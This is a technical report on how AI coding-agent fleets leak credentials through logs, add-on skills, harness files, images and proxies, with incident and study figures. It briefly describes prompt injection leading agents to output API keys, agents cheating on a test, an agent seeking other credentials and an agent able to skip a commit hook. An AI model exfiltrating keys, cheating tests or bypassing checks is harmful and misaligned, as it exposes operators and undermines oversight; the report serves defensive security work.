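Sandboxes isolate runs from each other, but central logging collects their records in one place. Operators use it because nobody can open 10,000 sandboxes one at a time to find out why a task keeps failing. LiteLLM sells a tool called Lens that looks for repeated failures across many traces. According to LiteLLM's *Moyai is now open source*, the company built it for groups of agents that generate more than 200,000 traces.

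Many keys start with a fixed prefix, so anyone who can search such a store can find those keys with a few queries. This weakens the protection that separate keys give. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 runs a day, each with its own key, and one run in 1,000 prints its key. The store gains ten keys a day. If it keeps records for 30 days, it holds about 300 keys, and one stolen login to the store exposes them all.

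Short lifetimes help much more here than separate keys do. Nearly all 300 keys in the store are still usable if each works for 30 days, but an average of only 0.4 are usable at any moment if each works for an hour. An intruder who keeps access to the store can still collect new keys as they arrive.

### How often skills print secrets

Debugging lines like the one in the example are common in agents' add-on skills. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace that listed 170,226 skills on February 12, 2026.

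The researchers first searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of careless or hostile credential handling, such as code that passes a key to a print command, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in a separate container that held fake credentials with unique markers, and recorded its network traffic, file changes and printed output. Each candidate ran three times normally and three times with material containing a hostile instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key.

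The 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or one hostile run went on to manual review. Three of the researchers then compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills, mostly because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the job. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. These 520 skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 separate issues.

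The careless skills account for 1,371 of the issues:

| Type of carelessness | Issues | Skills affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing credentials or returning them in responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials into the skill's code or documents | 249 | 107 |
| Passing credentials in commands or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files or command history | 5 | 5 |

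The paper's best-known figure is that debug logging causes 73.5% of vulnerabilities (1,007 of 1,371). This excludes 337 issues in malicious skills, most of which involve back doors or disguised code. Including them lowers the share to 59% of 1,708 issues. The category also includes credentials in API responses, so it is slightly wider than logging.

Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) as exploitable, meaning that they leaked a credential through at least one channel while running. The other 54 had credentials written into their code, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. Standard output was the most common channel, with 394 skills.

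"Exploitable" is a strong word for some of these leaks. A skill that prints a token puts it in the agent's context and logs, but a thief still has to question the agent or read the logs to get it. The paper also says these leaks happen in normal use, but 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of their three normal runs and were counted only because of the hostile runs. The other 283 (54%) leaked in at least two normal runs. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the sandbox stage should already have removed the 54 skills that leaked nothing while running.

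In this sample, 2.1% of skills printed or returned credentials, but all the skills came from one marketplace, and the rate may be quite different elsewhere. The ClawHub study described earlier found or estimated accidental leaks in only about 0.2% of that registry, though it did not check everything it had flagged. Chen and colleagues may also have missed some leaks, because their code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a secret from one variable to another, and each sandbox run stopped after two minutes. Neither study counts how often people use the faulty skills, so neither shows how likely a run is to print its key.

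The researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which removed the malicious ones. They recommend that harnesses strip recognisable credentials from standard output before it reaches the model. That would protect a fleet even when an operator installs a faulty skill in every sandbox.

### What happened to LiteLLM in October 2026

On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, the project's second such compromise that year. The company first suspected that the attacker had found engineers' GitHub tokens in a gateway's logs. Two days later, it replaced this explanation with another, so early reports were wrong to call the incident a log leak.

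Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports the company's early theory that the attacker had entered an internal gateway and copied GitHub tokens from it. LiteLLM had found an unfamiliar user account on the gateway, which was open to the internet. It had also seen Claude Code put a user's GitHub token in a response body in certain situations, and a gateway that logs response bodies would have kept the token.

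*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the final account. Jensen and Wang both work for LiteLLM and call their post definitive.

| Question | What LiteLLM suspected on October 21 | What LiteLLM confirmed on October 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the attacker get in? | Through a recently patched flaw in an internal gateway | With a master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May |
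| Where did the first GitHub token come from? | The gateway's logs | An internal platform for running agents |
| Where did two more GitHub tokens come from? | The same logs | Secrets available to the company's build workflows |

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental agent platform whose agents opened pull requests. The company soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days after the commit.

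The platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests. LiteLLM had given it one from the organisation owner's account without reducing its scope. The attacker took the token and could then change every repository the company had. They added workflows to internal repositories and used them to collect the secrets available during builds, including two engineers' GitHub tokens.

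The attacker first tried to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way, but failed because few people could approve it. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM normally requires approval from a special account tied to a device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway.

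The malicious version stayed on PyPI for less than two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

This is a very powerful shared credential in an agent system. A token that could only open pull requests in the repositories the agents worked on would probably not have let the attacker switch off the release controls. The attacker also used one of the accounts to delete workflow records, and Help Net Security reports that this limited what investigators could examine. An operator can prevent this loss of evidence by copying each record to a store where the runs' credentials can add entries but not delete them.

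### What redaction catches

Redaction means removing or masking secrets before a system stores a record. Most redaction filters search for some combination of the exact values of secrets the operator has listed, known key formats (such as the `ghp_` prefix on some GitHub tokens), and strings that look random.

Shannon entropy is a common measure of how random a string is. Each different character contributes −p × log₂(p), where p is its share of the string, and the sum of these contributions is the string's entropy in bits per character. A string with many different characters and few repeats scores high. A filter masks any string that scores above a chosen cut-off.

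The table uses an illustrative cut-off of 4.5 bits and a made-up password. The scores for the keys and the commit ID are averages for random strings of the same kind.

| String in the log | Entropy | List of known values | Known formats | Cut-off of 4.5 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random 40-character key | 4.8 | Caught | Caught if the format is listed | Caught |
| The same key encoded in Base64 | 4.8 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
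| Half of the key | 4.0 | Missed | Usually missed | Missed |
| The password `autumn-river-42` | 3.5 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A 40-character Git commit ID, which is harmless | 3.7 | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |

A credential can be encoded without anyone intending to hide it. Base64 is a standard way to write data using only common characters, and ordinary web logins use it to encode a user name and password in a header. If a program prints that header, neither the list nor the format search will find the password in the log. An operator can add encoded versions to the list, but each secret needs several entries because its encoded text changes with the characters before it. Finding a compressed or encrypted copy would require other methods.

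A key can be split when a program breaks long output into separate log entries, or when a gateway records a model's reply piece by piece as it arrives. A filter that checks each piece separately finds nothing that looks like a key, but anyone reading the log can join the pieces. Checking the joined text solves this, but the gateway has to hold the pieces until the reply is complete.

Passwords chosen by people are the hardest to catch with pattern matching. To catch `autumn-river-42`, the operator would have to lower the cut-off below 3.5 bits, and the filter would then also mask most commit IDs, which investigators need to see what code an agent changed. A list of known values catches the password only if the operator knows it is there. In the NordLayer case, the assistant read a file containing several passwords unrelated to its task. If each run has its own keys, the list also has to be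 updated every time a run starts.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested a filter that replaces a secret with a fake value of the same format before the transcript goes to the model provider. A trusted program on the operator's side puts the real value back when a tool needs it. None of 852 planted credentials got through the filter, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as with unfiltered transcripts. With a generic filter, task success fell to 2.5%. Generic filters can destroy details that an agent needs, such as which file is which.

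The result is encouraging, but the researchers used controlled transcripts and planted the secrets themselves. Zero leaks in 852 attempts is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 0.35% for similar secrets, and the rate could be higher for unusual ones. A filter between the harness and the provider keeps secrets out of the provider's copy and a gateway's log, but not out of terminal output that another service has already collected.

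Redaction code can itself cause failures. In September 2026, a LiteLLM customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory. The company had started passing its records of failed requests through an existing function that masks credentials. The function copied each record in a way that roughly doubled its size with every retry, and one process reached 61 GB. This happened only when the customer's model provider and cache failed at the same time, but an operator may be tempted to switch off a filter that brings down the gateway.

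### Leaving the bodies out

The alternative is to log only the time, run, tool, destination and size of each request, and leave out the command and its output. This keeps encoded keys, split keys and ordinary passwords out of the log, because the system doesn't have to recognise a credential to exclude it.

This protects only the bodies. In the March LiteLLM fault and the Braintrust fault, the credentials were in headers or metadata. Braintrust fixed its fault by recording only fields on an approved list. This is safer than removing fields known to be dangerous, because a new field stays out of the trace until somebody approves it.

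Without message contents, investigators could see that a run sent 2 MB to GitHub but not what it sent, or that it read a web page but not which hidden instruction it followed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which tests methods of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, describes each step's inputs and outputs as essential for this task but acknowledges that they can expose private information. In the OpenAI case, investigators without message contents could have counted the agents' requests to the package mirror, but they would have struggled to learn that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

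Without recorded bodies, an operator also can't check whether a run printed its key, so they would have to treat every credential in a suspect sandbox as exposed. That takes little work if the run had one short-lived key, but much more if it had the fleet's shared key.

Partial redaction may keep more of the evidence. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) rewrites agents' traces so that other people cannot copy the working methods in them, but preserves the parts an auditor would need. It protects procedures, though, and redacting a credential leaves less room for error because one missed copy is enough to expose it.

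An operator can also store the metadata and the bodies separately. Developers search the metadata, while the bodies go to an encrypted store that only a few investigators can open and that deletes them after a set time. That time is hard to choose. LiteLLM's attacker got in on October 10 and the company noticed on October 21, so a store that deleted bodies after seven days would have lost the record of the break-in before anyone looked for it. A store that kept them for 30 days would still have had the record, but it would also have held every credential that the fleet had printed in the previous month.

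## How do the files an agent writes expose a credential?

A credential can remain in a file long after the run that wrote the file ends, and often nobody has set a date for deleting the file. The bug-fixing agent writes files such as code, settings, notes and build outputs as part of its task. Its harness writes other files for its own use, including saved permissions, transcripts and memory (notes that the agent reads in later sessions).

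Credentials get into task files during ordinary work. If a test fails because it can't log in, the agent may write the token into the test's settings file. It may include the database password in a handover note so that a colleague can deploy the change. If the project is a website, its build tool may copy credentials from environment variables into the JavaScript that every visitor downloads. The agent may also copy code that contains a credential from an add-on skill.

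A reviewer will probably see the task files, since they appear in the pull request, but hardly anyone reads the files that the harness writes. Telling the model never to write secrets doesn't keep them out of the harness's files, because the harness creates those itself. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that Claude Code's transcripts keep a plain text copy of any token that a user pastes into a prompt or that the agent reads from a file. If the agent writes a secret into a new file, Claude Code stores a second copy in its file history folder. A secret in a memory file is also sent to the model provider again whenever a new session loads that file.

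### How a file outlives its run

**Commits.** Git keeps every committed version of a file, so a token that an agent commits stays in the repository's history even if the next commit removes it. Clones and forks (copies of the repository under other accounts) normally include that history.

**Packages and artifacts.** A publishing tool bundles files from the project folder, which may contain a credential, and uploads them to a registry, where strangers and package mirrors can download them. Build services also store artifacts, such as test reports and compiled programs, where anyone with access to the project can get them.

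Many fleets keep a shared cache of downloaded packages and partly built code so that later runs start faster. If a run saves a folder that contains a login file, every run that restores the cache receives that file. In a similar way, agents left key material in OpenAI's package mirror, and a later evaluation picked it up.

Some operators reuse a sandbox for several tasks, or attach its disk to a new one, because starting with a clean sandbox is slow. The next task can then read any files the previous task left behind, including any that contain credentials.

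A **snapshot** is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and sometimes of its memory. An operator can start any number of new sandboxes from it, so a forgotten file that contains a credential can end up in every sandbox in the fleet.

### One login file in a base image

Suppose an engineer preparing a base image for the fleet needs code from a private repository. The engineer logs in with GitHub's command-line tool, downloads the code and saves a snapshot. The tool has written the engineer's token to a plain text file, which is now part of the image.

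If the fleet starts 10,000 sandboxes a day from this image, 70,000 sandboxes will have held the token after a week. If each sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the token, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance of at least one leak is 63% on the first day and 99.9% over the week.

Even if the operator gives every run its own one-hour key, each sandbox also holds the engineer's token. A classic token gives access to every repository the engineer can write to, and it works until it expires or somebody revokes it. The fleet is unintentionally sharing a credential again, and that credential isn't in the operator's records of issued keys.

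Based on the image counts given earlier, a login file in one of Amazon's task images would reach roughly 300 to 1,100 sandboxes in an average training job. At DeepSeek, a login file in the more widely used of the two base images would have reached at least half of that week's workspaces.

Deleting the file later may not remove it from the image. A container image consists of layers, each recording changes to the layers beneath it. If the engineer deletes the login file in a new layer, programs in the sandbox can no longer open it, but anyone who can download the image can extract it from the older layer. A snapshot that includes memory can also preserve a token that a running program was using at the time, even if the token was never in a file.

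The operator can avoid both problems by taking the snapshot before any credential enters the sandbox. If the snapshot already contains a token, revoking the token makes every copy useless, whereas rebuilding the image protects only the sandboxes that start afterwards.

Secrets are common in public container images, though no public study appears to have counted login files in private agent images. Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images with exposed secrets* reports on a scan of Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, by the security company Flare. In November 2025, Flare found exposed keys in 10,456 images, nearly half of which contained at least five secrets.

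*Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026), by the software security company Binarly, describes a separate scan that validated 199 credentials on Docker Hub, including 81 for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. Binarly also reported two GitHub tokens with no expiry date in public development images for the open-source database projects Apache Doris and Apache Impala. The tokens exposed private Apache infrastructure and allowed anyone holding one to change source code wherever its account had write access. Development images resemble an agent's base image because both contain the tools needed to build a project.

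### What "don't ask again" saved

Researchers have studied one harness file in detail, the list of permissions that Claude Code saves. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder and can then run that command without asking. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives examples of a rule that permits any command beginning with `npm test` and a rule that permits only one exact command. The exact command contains an access token, so Claude Code saves the token in the file as part of the rule.

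Apiiro, which sells application security products, searched public GitHub repositories for this file between November 1 and 3, 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, and 1,122 of those copies (1.1%) contained a total of 1,379 different secrets, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories includes secrets found outside those copies, although some news reports attribute the whole total to the copies. Another 734 secrets were in older versions of the file that remained in Git's history. The remaining 426 came from other places, such as saved transcripts and a second settings file that teams share on purpose.

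The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon cloud keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One had exposed the owner's password for the database of a medical records app. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key did.

The secrets had been public for a long time. The median time since the first commit of one of these files was 217 days, and in 118 repositories that commit was over a year old. The same secrets were also in 211 forks made from 74 of the repositories.

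Apiiro saw the same behaviour with two recent Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the harness. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to save complete approved commands in a project file by default.

Anthropic had tried to keep the file out of Git. When Claude Code first creates the file in a repository, it adds the name to the user's global ignore list, which tells Git on that computer to skip the file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* explains that the list doesn't cover a clone on another machine, because it isn't part of the project. It also doesn't cover a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that somebody has already committed.

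A line in the project's own `.gitignore` file would be copied with the project. But Git gives a tool's maker no way to mark a file as unsuitable for committing, as Nesbitt (2026) found while building a tool that also stores sensitive information. The maker has to edit the ignore file in somebody else's repository or hope that the user does.

The global list also affects only Git, and npm decides what goes into a package using lists inside the project. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, by the security company Lakera, warns that a project published as an npm package may well include the settings file. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), Lakera found the file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and 33 of those files contained credentials. That is 1 in 13, compared with 1 in 93 of the copies on GitHub, although the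 two companies may have defined a secret differently.

An unattended fleet has nobody to choose "don't ask again", so its runs probably create few of these rules. But if a developer has committed the file, every run that clones the repository gets the developer's password, and any package the run installs can read it.

### Who committed the settings files?

News reports differ on what another of Apiiro's figures, 539 of 1,105 repositories, counts. Cybernews's summary says Claude co-authored commits that exposed real secrets in those 539. IT Post and Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) say only that, in 539 (49%) of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the settings file.

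That commit may have added the secret, or it may have added a harmless rule to a file that already contained the secret. The figure therefore shows that Claude Code often helped commit a file that its own ignore rule should have excluded, but not how often it committed the secret.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said on Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets and that the team was looking for ways to prevent the leaks, such as basic secret scanning. Cherny also recommended auto mode, which doesn't depend on a list of saved permissions. iTnews reports that Cherny agreed when a reader pointed out that auto mode could cause the same exposure. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

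Cherny argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when Claude Code creates it. GitGuardian disagrees, according to Infobae, because in all of the roughly 3,000 cases it examined, the secret was in a rule with the exact form that Claude Code's permission prompt produces. This is strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show who committed them. Some people may have committed the file deliberately, and the gaps in the ignore rule can explain how others committed it by accident.

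GitGuardian's count is much larger than Apiiro's because it includes everything pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and November 7, 2026, even if somebody has since removed it. The company found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of the credentials (17%) worked when it detected them. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, but GitGuardian doesn't know why.

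GitGuardian also found 613 secrets in public Docker Hub images. One token for Cloudflare, a web services company, appeared in 559 versions of the same image. Deleting the settings file from GitHub would leave all 559 copies online.

### Do commits made with AI leak more secrets?

The Claude Code leak rate mentioned earlier, 3.2% of public commits against a baseline of 1.5%, comes from GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) and covers 2025. GitGuardian describes the rate as an average across the year, so it may have been higher or lower in particular months.

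GitGuardian calls these commits "co-authored", which suggests it identified them by the co-author line that Claude Code adds to commit messages by default. Users can turn this line off, and commits of code copied from a chat window don't have it, so this method would miss some commits made with AI. The line also doesn't show how much of the commit the model wrote. A developer could have typed the secret and asked Claude Code only to make the commit.

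The difference could come partly from commit size. If every line of code has the same small chance of containing a secret, a commit with twice as many lines has nearly twice the chance. Claude Code's commits would then only have to be about 2.2 times as long as average to explain the whole gap. This is plausible because agents can write a lot of code quickly, but it can't be confirmed from per-commit rates.

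The type of project matters too. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret in the report were for AI services. Claude Code users may be more likely to build software that calls these services, and so have more keys to leak. More of them may also be beginners, or be working on new projects that don't yet have a safe place for secrets.

The settings file shows that a coding agent can cause leaks directly, but leaks through that file probably explain little of the 2025 gap because they peaked in April 2026. A better test would compare secrets per line in commits made by the same developers, in the same repositories, with and without the agent. If Claude Code's commits still leaked more, the agent would be a much more likely cause.

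A fleet operator's exposure depends on the number of commits as well as the share that contain secrets. If each run makes one public commit and 3.2% of those commits contain a secret, 1,000 runs would publish about 32 commits with secrets, even if the developers would have leaked just as often without AI. Many of those secrets might not be the operator's, and most company fleets commit to private repositories, where fewer people could see the secrets.

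### Scanning, write limits and deletion

An operator can scan files before each commit, restrict where a run can write, and delete the sandbox after the run. The table shows how each measure affects the copies described above.

| Where the copy is | Scanning before a commit | Restricting writes | Deleting the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git commit | Catches secrets that the scanner recognises | Little help, because the agent has to edit the project | Too late once the agent has pushed the commit |
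| Published package | Misses files that Git ignores but the package includes | Helps if the harness keeps its files outside the project | Too late |
| Uploaded artifact | Misses it | Little help if the run has to upload its results | Too late |
| Shared cache | Misses it | Prevents it if runs can only read the cache | Misses it |
| Reused disk | Misses it | Helps if the run can write only to temporary storage | Works if the operator deletes the disk too |
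| Snapshot | Misses it | Little help, because the snapshot includes every file on the disk | Misses any snapshot that already exists |

Scanners miss many secrets even in the files they check. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 settings files that contained secrets. gitleaks flagged 564 of the files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they flagged 81% of the files and missed the other 215.

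Like the log filters in the previous section, these tools often miss ordinary passwords, and a password typed into a database command can look like any other word. The true miss rate may be higher than 19%, because Apiiro counted a value only if it matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public server. Its figures may therefore exclude passwords for internal databases.

An operator who issues a run's credentials can search for their exact values instead. The tool in Willison's *scan-for-secrets 0.1* (2026) does this for people who want to publish their agents' transcripts. It also looks for common encodings of those values, such as versions with the backslashes that some file formats add. A search for known values would miss the engineer's forgotten token in the base image and any password that came with the repository.

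A scan can miss commits if it runs in a pre-commit hook, which is a script that Git runs on the local machine before it records a commit. Git doesn't copy hooks when it clones a repository, so the operator has to install the hook in every sandbox. An agent trying to finish its task could also skip the hook with a standard Git option.

A check on the code-hosting server covers every run and can reject a secret before it reaches the shared repository. GitLab recommends a rule that blocks Claude Code's settings file by name. The rule checks only newly added files, so secrets can still be added to a copy already in the repository. If an administrator sets the rule for a group of projects, it applies only to projects created later, so existing projects need their own rule. GitLab also sells a scanner that checks the contents of each push, whatever the file is called.

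Write restrictions are of limited use in keeping credentials out of commits and packages, because both are made from the project folder, where the agent must be able to write. Blocking writes to `.claude` would stop the harness from saving a command that contains a token there, but the agent could still put the token in a deployment note. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found secrets in agents' notes and memory files too. The restriction may also apply only to shell commands and not to the harness, as with some of the Claude Code rules described in the first section.

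Restrictions work better on storage that runs share. The operator can let runs read a shared cache but not write to it, and fill it with a separate job that has no valuable credentials. A run then can't leave a secret in the cache where other runs can read it. But it also can't save a newly downloaded package there, so later runs may have to download it again.

Deleting a sandbox removes the login files, transcripts and memory stored inside it, as long as the operator also deletes any attached disks. Transcripts that the harness stores elsewhere remain. Operators may also keep sandboxes from failed runs so that developers can examine them, and those sandboxes may be the most likely to contain an error message with a credential in it.

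Apiiro advises owners of exposed settings files to replace every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up. Removing the file first would leave working keys in the history, forks and clones, and the owner may not be able to find or delete all the copies.

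## Does keeping the credential outside the sandbox close these paths?

Scanning, redaction and deletion deal with secrets already in the sandbox, while a credential-injecting proxy keeps them out. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real credential to approved requests on their way to the internet, so code in the sandbox can use the credential but has no copy to steal. This prevents most of the leaks described so far, but hostile code can still misuse the access during a run, and the proxy becomes a valuable target for attackers.

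### One request through the proxy

Suppose the bug-fixing agent is ready to open its pull request.

1. The agent runs GitHub's command-line tool, which sends a request with a placeholder where the token would normally be.
2. The request reaches the proxy, which checks the destination against the operator's rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the proxy opens an encrypted connection to GitHub.
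4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub creates the pull request, and the proxy passes GitHub's reply back to the sandbox.

Some proxies just add a header and need no placeholder. But many programs check that they have a key before they send anything. Varlock's *Credential proxy* describes a tool that lets developers choose a placeholder in the format of a real key, so that these checks accept it.

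Encryption complicates the third step. A web request is normally encrypted from the program to the service, so a proxy that only passed it along couldn't change the header. The proxy therefore makes two encrypted connections, one with the sandbox and one with the service, and can read everything that passes between them. This works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate as if it were GitHub's. *Local Agent Proxy*, from the secret-management company Infisical, describes a proxy that creates a certificate authority on the user's machine and sets six environment variables that make common tools trust it. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox.

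### Fetching credentials on demand

A proxy can store credentials or fetch them when a request needs one. In LangChain's LangSmith platform, the operator can set up a callback, a web address that supplies credentials. When a sandbox contacts a service and the proxy has no saved credential for it, the proxy sends the service's host name and port to the callback. The callback returns the headers to add, and the proxy reuses them for a period the operator chooses. If the callback fails or returns a malformed response, the proxy rejects the sandbox's request, as Loganathan explains.

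If Infisical's proxy can't apply a credential, it instead forwards the request as the agent sent it, and the service usually replies with a login error. Neither approach leaks the secret. Rejection makes the fault easier to diagnose, but a broken callback then stops every run that needs a new credential. Either way, the agent sees a failed request and may look for another credential, much as the assistant in the NordLayer case did when its configuration file was missing.

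Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, can fetch a secret from a password manager, from Amazon's secret store or by running a command on the host. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, it reuses a fetched secret for 55 minutes by default, so an operator who replaces a key may have to wait for the proxy to pick up the new one. If the operator changes a stored secret shared by all sandboxes, running sandboxes don't get the new value until somebody recreates them.

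### Three designs

| | LangSmith | Docker Sandboxes | Infisical's local proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the proxy runs | On the sandbox's outgoing network path | On the computer that hosts the sandbox | On the same computer as the agent, outside its sandbox |
| How requests reach it | The network sends them there, whatever the program's settings | The proxy intercepts outgoing web requests | Programs follow their proxy settings, and the sandbox normally blocks other routes |
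| What the sandbox holds | No key | The placeholder `proxy-managed` | A placeholder or nothing |
| Where the credential comes from | A stored secret or a callback | The computer's keychain, a password manager or a command | Infisical's secret store |
| If no credential is available | Rejects the request if the callback fails | Starts an unattended sandbox without the credential if nobody has approved its use | Forwards the request without the credential |

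Each design has exceptions or settings that can weaken it. In Docker Sandboxes, a kit (a packaged agent configuration) can request that the real token from an OAuth login be passed into the sandbox. If a user logs in from inside a sandbox that runs a third-party agent, the real token also ends up there. On Linux servers without a keychain, which are common in fleets, Docker stores secrets in a file that any program with read permission can copy. Infisical lets users pass real environment variables to the agent. It also lets them turn the sandbox off, and then the agent can read the credential files on the machine.

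### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's version of this design on September 27, 2026. In Corvic's system, the agent names a connector, a stored record that pairs a service's address with its credential. The vault adds the credential only to requests for that address. The researchers ran code inside the sandbox to look for the credential and fixed the expected result of each check in advance.

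They ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. All 16 checks gave the expected result:

- GitHub accepted a request from code that held no token.
- The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none contained anything that looked like a credential. None of 12 common credential files existed.
- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential.
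- OpenAI's API rejected requests because they had no login, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to them.

The FRED connector did not work because the vault sent the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues describe this as a safe failure because nothing leaked. It also weakens the experiment. No successful request confirms that the vault was sending the FRED key at all, so the key's absence from the echo services' replies proves little. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because it included a successful request.

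The researchers acknowledge that 16 hand-picked checks can't give a failure rate. They also did not test redirects, a destination under an attacker's control, or many requests at once. For a fleet, the missing load test matters most, because a proxy that serves thousands of sandboxes must never attach one run's credential to another run's request.

### What changes on each path

| Exposure path | What the proxy removes | What remains |
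| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | Commands can't print the key, and injected instructions can't send it to an attacker | Injected instructions can make requests that the proxy authenticates, and a reply may contain a key |
| Package install | Install scripts and startup files find only placeholders | Malicious code can use the proxy while the sandbox runs, and can get credentials from the metadata service unless the operator blocks it |
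| Log line | Transcripts and traces from the sandbox contain only placeholders | The proxy's own logs may contain real keys, as LiteLLM's did in March 2026 |
| File write | Commits, caches and snapshots contain only placeholders | Passwords that came with the repository, and tokens from a login inside the sandbox |

A proxy protects only the credentials that the operator moves into it. In the NordLayer case, a proxy could have supplied the GitLab token, but the assistant would still have leaked the production passwords if they had stayed in the configuration file.

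### Using a key without holding it

The proxy can identify the sandbox that sent a request, but usually not the program inside it. If a malicious install script contacts GitHub, the proxy adds the token to the request as it would for the agent. The script can't copy the token, but it can read private repositories, change code or delete branches, as far as the token's permissions and the proxy's rules allow.

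Under the earlier exposure formula, 10,000 one-hour runs that all hold the same 30-day key have an expected exposure of about 4.55 million task-hours. Putting the key behind a proxy reduces this to about 6,300 task-hours, because an attacker can use the key only until the compromised run ends. A shared key that expires after an hour gives the same exposure, while separate one-hour keys reduce it to 1 task-hour. A proxy limits how long an attacker has access, but the attacker can still reach everything the shared key opens unless the operator also gives each run its own key or its own rules.

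Rules can restrict the kind of request as well as the destination. In one of Loganathan's examples, the proxy adds a GitHub token only to requests whose path starts with `/repos/` or is `/user`. That rule still covers every repository the token can open. To limit access to one repository, the operator would need to name it in the rule or use a narrower token. Docker's built-in GitHub rule is much broader and adds the token to requests for six domains, including GitHub's site for sharing snippets of text, which the bug fix does not need.

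Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for injected instructions fell from 25 to 12, and the score for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They recommend that fixed rules outside the model check each request's method, path and volume, and that a person approve actions such as deletion and publication. Few operators of large fleets could have a person approve every such action, so most would have to rely on the rules.

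SSH keys raise the same problem. Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, the login helper described in the first section, into the sandbox. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on a Docker blog post from August 2026, notes that malicious code in the sandbox can use the private key while the code is running but can't copy the key. Docker's network rules limit which servers the code can reach over SSH. Infisical avoids the problem by removing the SSH agent's address from the AI agent's environment.

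### Replies that contain the key

A proxy controls where a credential goes but not what the service does with it. If the service includes the credential in its reply, the proxy may pass it into the sandbox. From there it can reach the model's context, the logs and any file the agent writes. Anyone who finds it can use it from anywhere.

Varlock says that real services rarely return a secret in their replies, but that debugging pages and some error messages can. Its proxy searches replies for the real value and replaces it with the placeholder. The search covers only uncompressed text of up to 2 MB and finds only exact copies, and programs in the sandbox can avoid it by requesting compressed replies. Varlock therefore describes the search as an extra precaution and advises users to send a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it.

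The echo services in the Corvic test don't settle this question because the vault was not supposed to send them a credential, so they had no credential to return. A better test would use a service that is authorized to receive the credential and repeats it in an error message.

When a user signs in through OAuth, the login server's reply is supposed to contain a credential, called a token. Docker's proxy can recognize that reply, so it normally keeps the token on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder. An unfamiliar service that issues new keys on request would need its own proxy rule, or the agent would receive a working key.

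### Traffic that bypasses the proxy

Most of these proxies handle only web requests. Infisical's supports HTTP and HTTPS, so Git has to connect over HTTPS instead of SSH. If Varlock manages a host's credential, programs can't contact that host using gRPC or WebSockets, two common protocols for exchanging data with a server. Databases usually use their own protocols, so an operator whose agent has to query a database may still need to put the password in the sandbox.

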